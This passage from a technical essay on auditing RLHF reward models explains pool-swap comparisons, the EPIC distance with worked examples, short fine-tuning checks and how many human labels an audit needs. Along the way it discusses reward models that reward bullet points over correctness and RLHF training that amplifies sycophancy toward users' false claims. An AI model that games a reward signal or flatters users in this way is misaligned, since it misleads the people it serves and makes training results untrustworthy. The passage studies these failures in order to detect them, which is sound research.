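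The audit doesn't apply to reward models without references, such as Li and colleagues' caption scorer. The nearest equivalent is to change the prompt. Elle put a description of a person from a particular group before each survey question to see whether the scores would move towards that group's opinions. The descriptions had small effects and didn't reliably improve the match.

### Do different pools teach different values?

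To find out what a reward model learned from its policy pool, a developer can train two models on pools with no policies in common, keeping the backbone, prompts and settings the same. The developer then scores the same new pairs with both models and looks at where their rankings differ.

Some disagreement is due to chance, so the developer should also train two models on the same pool with different random seeds. If those two disagree on 8% of pairs and the models from different pools disagree on 20%, the choice of pool accounts for roughly the other 12 points. The extra disagreement would be worrying if it were concentrated in areas such as medical advice or refusals instead of spread thinly over pairs of nearly equal quality.

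Li and colleagues came close to this when they trained two caption scorers on separate halves of their edits. The two scorers tied on a benchmark, which is a reason to compare individual rankings as well as total scores. Repeating POLAR-7B's pre-training would be very expensive, but Dou and colleagues also trained versions with as few as 50 million parameters. A developer could start by training a model of that size with the 78 snapshots of one InternLM3 model left out.

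Two pools can share a bias. If the stronger models in both pools use more bullet points, both reward models may learn to reward bullet points, and their agreement would not show whether bullet points should be rewarded.

### How far apart are two reward models?

Raw scores from two reward models aren't comparable, because each has its own scale and may add a different constant for each prompt. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that ignores such differences, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or *EPIC*. They designed it for tasks with many steps, where a reward R(s, a, s′) depends on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′, and later rewards count less by a discount factor γ. The first step puts each reward in a standard form:

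$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. This removes *potential shaping*, a kind of bonus that changes the rewards but not which policy is best. The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen sample of situations, called the coverage distribution:

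$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

For a chatbot's reward model, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and there is no next state. The terms with γ therefore drop out, and the first step subtracts each prompt's average score. Suppose one model scores three answers to a first prompt at 2, 1 and 0, and three answers to a second prompt at 12, 11 and 10. Another model scores the same answers at 5, 3 and 1 for the first prompt and −5, −7 and −9 for the second. The raw scores have a correlation of −0.89, although both models rank the answers to each prompt identically. After subtracting the averages, the correlation is 1 and the EPIC distance is 0.

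Two reward models can be a small distance apart and still differ on something important. For example, one might add 4.39 points for bullet points and 0.98 for correctness, as in the earlier pool of two policies, while another adds 4.39 for bullet points but *subtracts* 0.98 for correctness. On answers that have each feature half the time, independently, the correlation between their scores is 0.91 and the distance is only 0.22, because bullet points account for most of the variation. Developers should therefore also calculate the distance on pairs matched for style.

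Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret from training on one reward when the other is correct. The limit grows in proportion to K, the largest factor by which any situation is more common under the best policies than in the coverage distribution. This guarantee is nearly useless for language models because, without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the best policy always gives its single top-scoring answer. That answer might make up a billionth of any realistic sample, which would make K about a billion. *STARC* (2023) also proves that no distance of this type is *sound*, which roughly means that a small distance guarantees a small loss relative to what is at stake. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values can be inaccurate. For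 a chatbot, sampling answers from the policy to be trained at least compares the rewards on relevant answers.

EPIC also doesn't show which of two reward models is right. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a cluster of many models is more likely to be correct, because several methods reached a similar result. That is doubtful when the models share a backbone. Christian and colleagues found in their token search that a reward model's leanings follow its backbone, so ten models built on Llama could agree for that reason alone.

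### What changes after a short training run?

The last audit fine-tunes a policy briefly and measures which behaviours changed. Before starting, the developer lists behaviours to track, such as accuracy, length, hedging, refusals and agreement with mistaken users, and predicts how each will move. If a share p of the policy's answers has some feature, and those answers score higher than the rest by a given gap on average, the formula for the ideal policy implies that light training changes the share by about

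$$\frac{p(1-p)\times\text{gap}}{\beta}$$

For example, if 20% of answers agree with a user's false claim, the reward gap is 0.5 and β is 5, agreement should rise by about 1.6 percentage points. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) predicts the direction of change from the same kind of gap, the difference between the average rewards for agreeing with a false claim and for correcting it.

Fan and colleagues' policy gained a lot from a reward model whose scoring layer was untrained, so a developer should repeat the run with such a layer as a control and attribute only the difference to what the reward model learned. A large change in something nobody wanted to change would be a bad result, especially if the intended behaviour hardly changes.

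A clean result is weaker evidence because policies often improve before they collapse, and a short run may end before the collapse. Gleave and colleagues also describe how good behavior can hide an error in the reward model. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The policy goes to A and appears well trained. If A later becomes impossible, the policy goes to C, the user's least preferred outcome. Examining the reward model's full ranking would have revealed the mistake.

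### How many human labels does an audit need?

Several of these audits need people to say which answer is better, but not very many people. To estimate how often a reward model agrees with human judgements, within a margin m and with 95% confidence, the number of pairs needed is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

where p is the true rate of agreement. The worst case is p = 0.5, which for a margin of 3 points gives 1,067 pairs, or about 1,070. POLAR's staff ranked answers to 150,000 prompts, so this is under 1% as many. At Lambert's prices it would cost somewhere between a thousand and ten thousand dollars. With 100 pairs, as in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests of single features, the margin is about 10 points.

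The estimate applies only to prompts like those in the sample. If 2% of them are jailbreaks, 1,070 pairs include about 21, and the margin of error for jailbreaks alone is 21 points. A developer who wants the full sample's margin of error on each of ten kinds of prompt needs about 1,070 pairs of each kind. Several pairs from the same prompt also give less information than the same number from different prompts.

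Choosing between two reward models takes fewer labels, because only the pairs on which they disagree need judging. Where both pick the same answer, they are both right or both wrong. If two models from a pool swap disagree on 1,000 of 5,000 pairs, labelling those 1,000 gives the difference in their accuracy over all 5,000 to within about 1.2 points.

### Doesn't an audit bring human judgement back?

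An auditor needs some idea of a good answer to call a result bad, so the audit seems to bring back the judgement that pre-training was supposed to avoid. This objection is correct, though limited. The pool swap and EPIC can measure disagreement without a standard, but they can't show which model to keep. Ghazaryan and Dönmez call this kind of evaluation "inherently normative", and Elle stresses that the survey questions have no correct answers.

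An audit states its standard openly and needs far fewer labels than training. Fein and colleagues, for example, write down the order they expect: a direct correct answer, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, then a direct wrong one. A doctor who thinks some correct answers should be hedged could change the order and rerun the test. No one can do the same with the weight POLAR's pre-training gave to vocabulary, because that weight was never written down.

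*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) makes the reward model itself similarly open. The model scores answers against a written rubric, so a developer can see how much each criterion contributes and change it. In one version, people require that desirable behaviours never lower the score and undesirable ones never raise it, and the training labels determine how much each behaviour counts.

However, using fewer human labels doesn't necessarily reduce their influence. If a developer trains 20 reward models and keeps the one that agrees best with 1,070 human judgements, the people who made those judgements have chosen the model's values. The selected model's measured agreement will also be too high, because even if all 20 models were equally good, luck could put the best result about 3 points above its true value. The developer should therefore test the selected model on a second sample not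 used in the selection.
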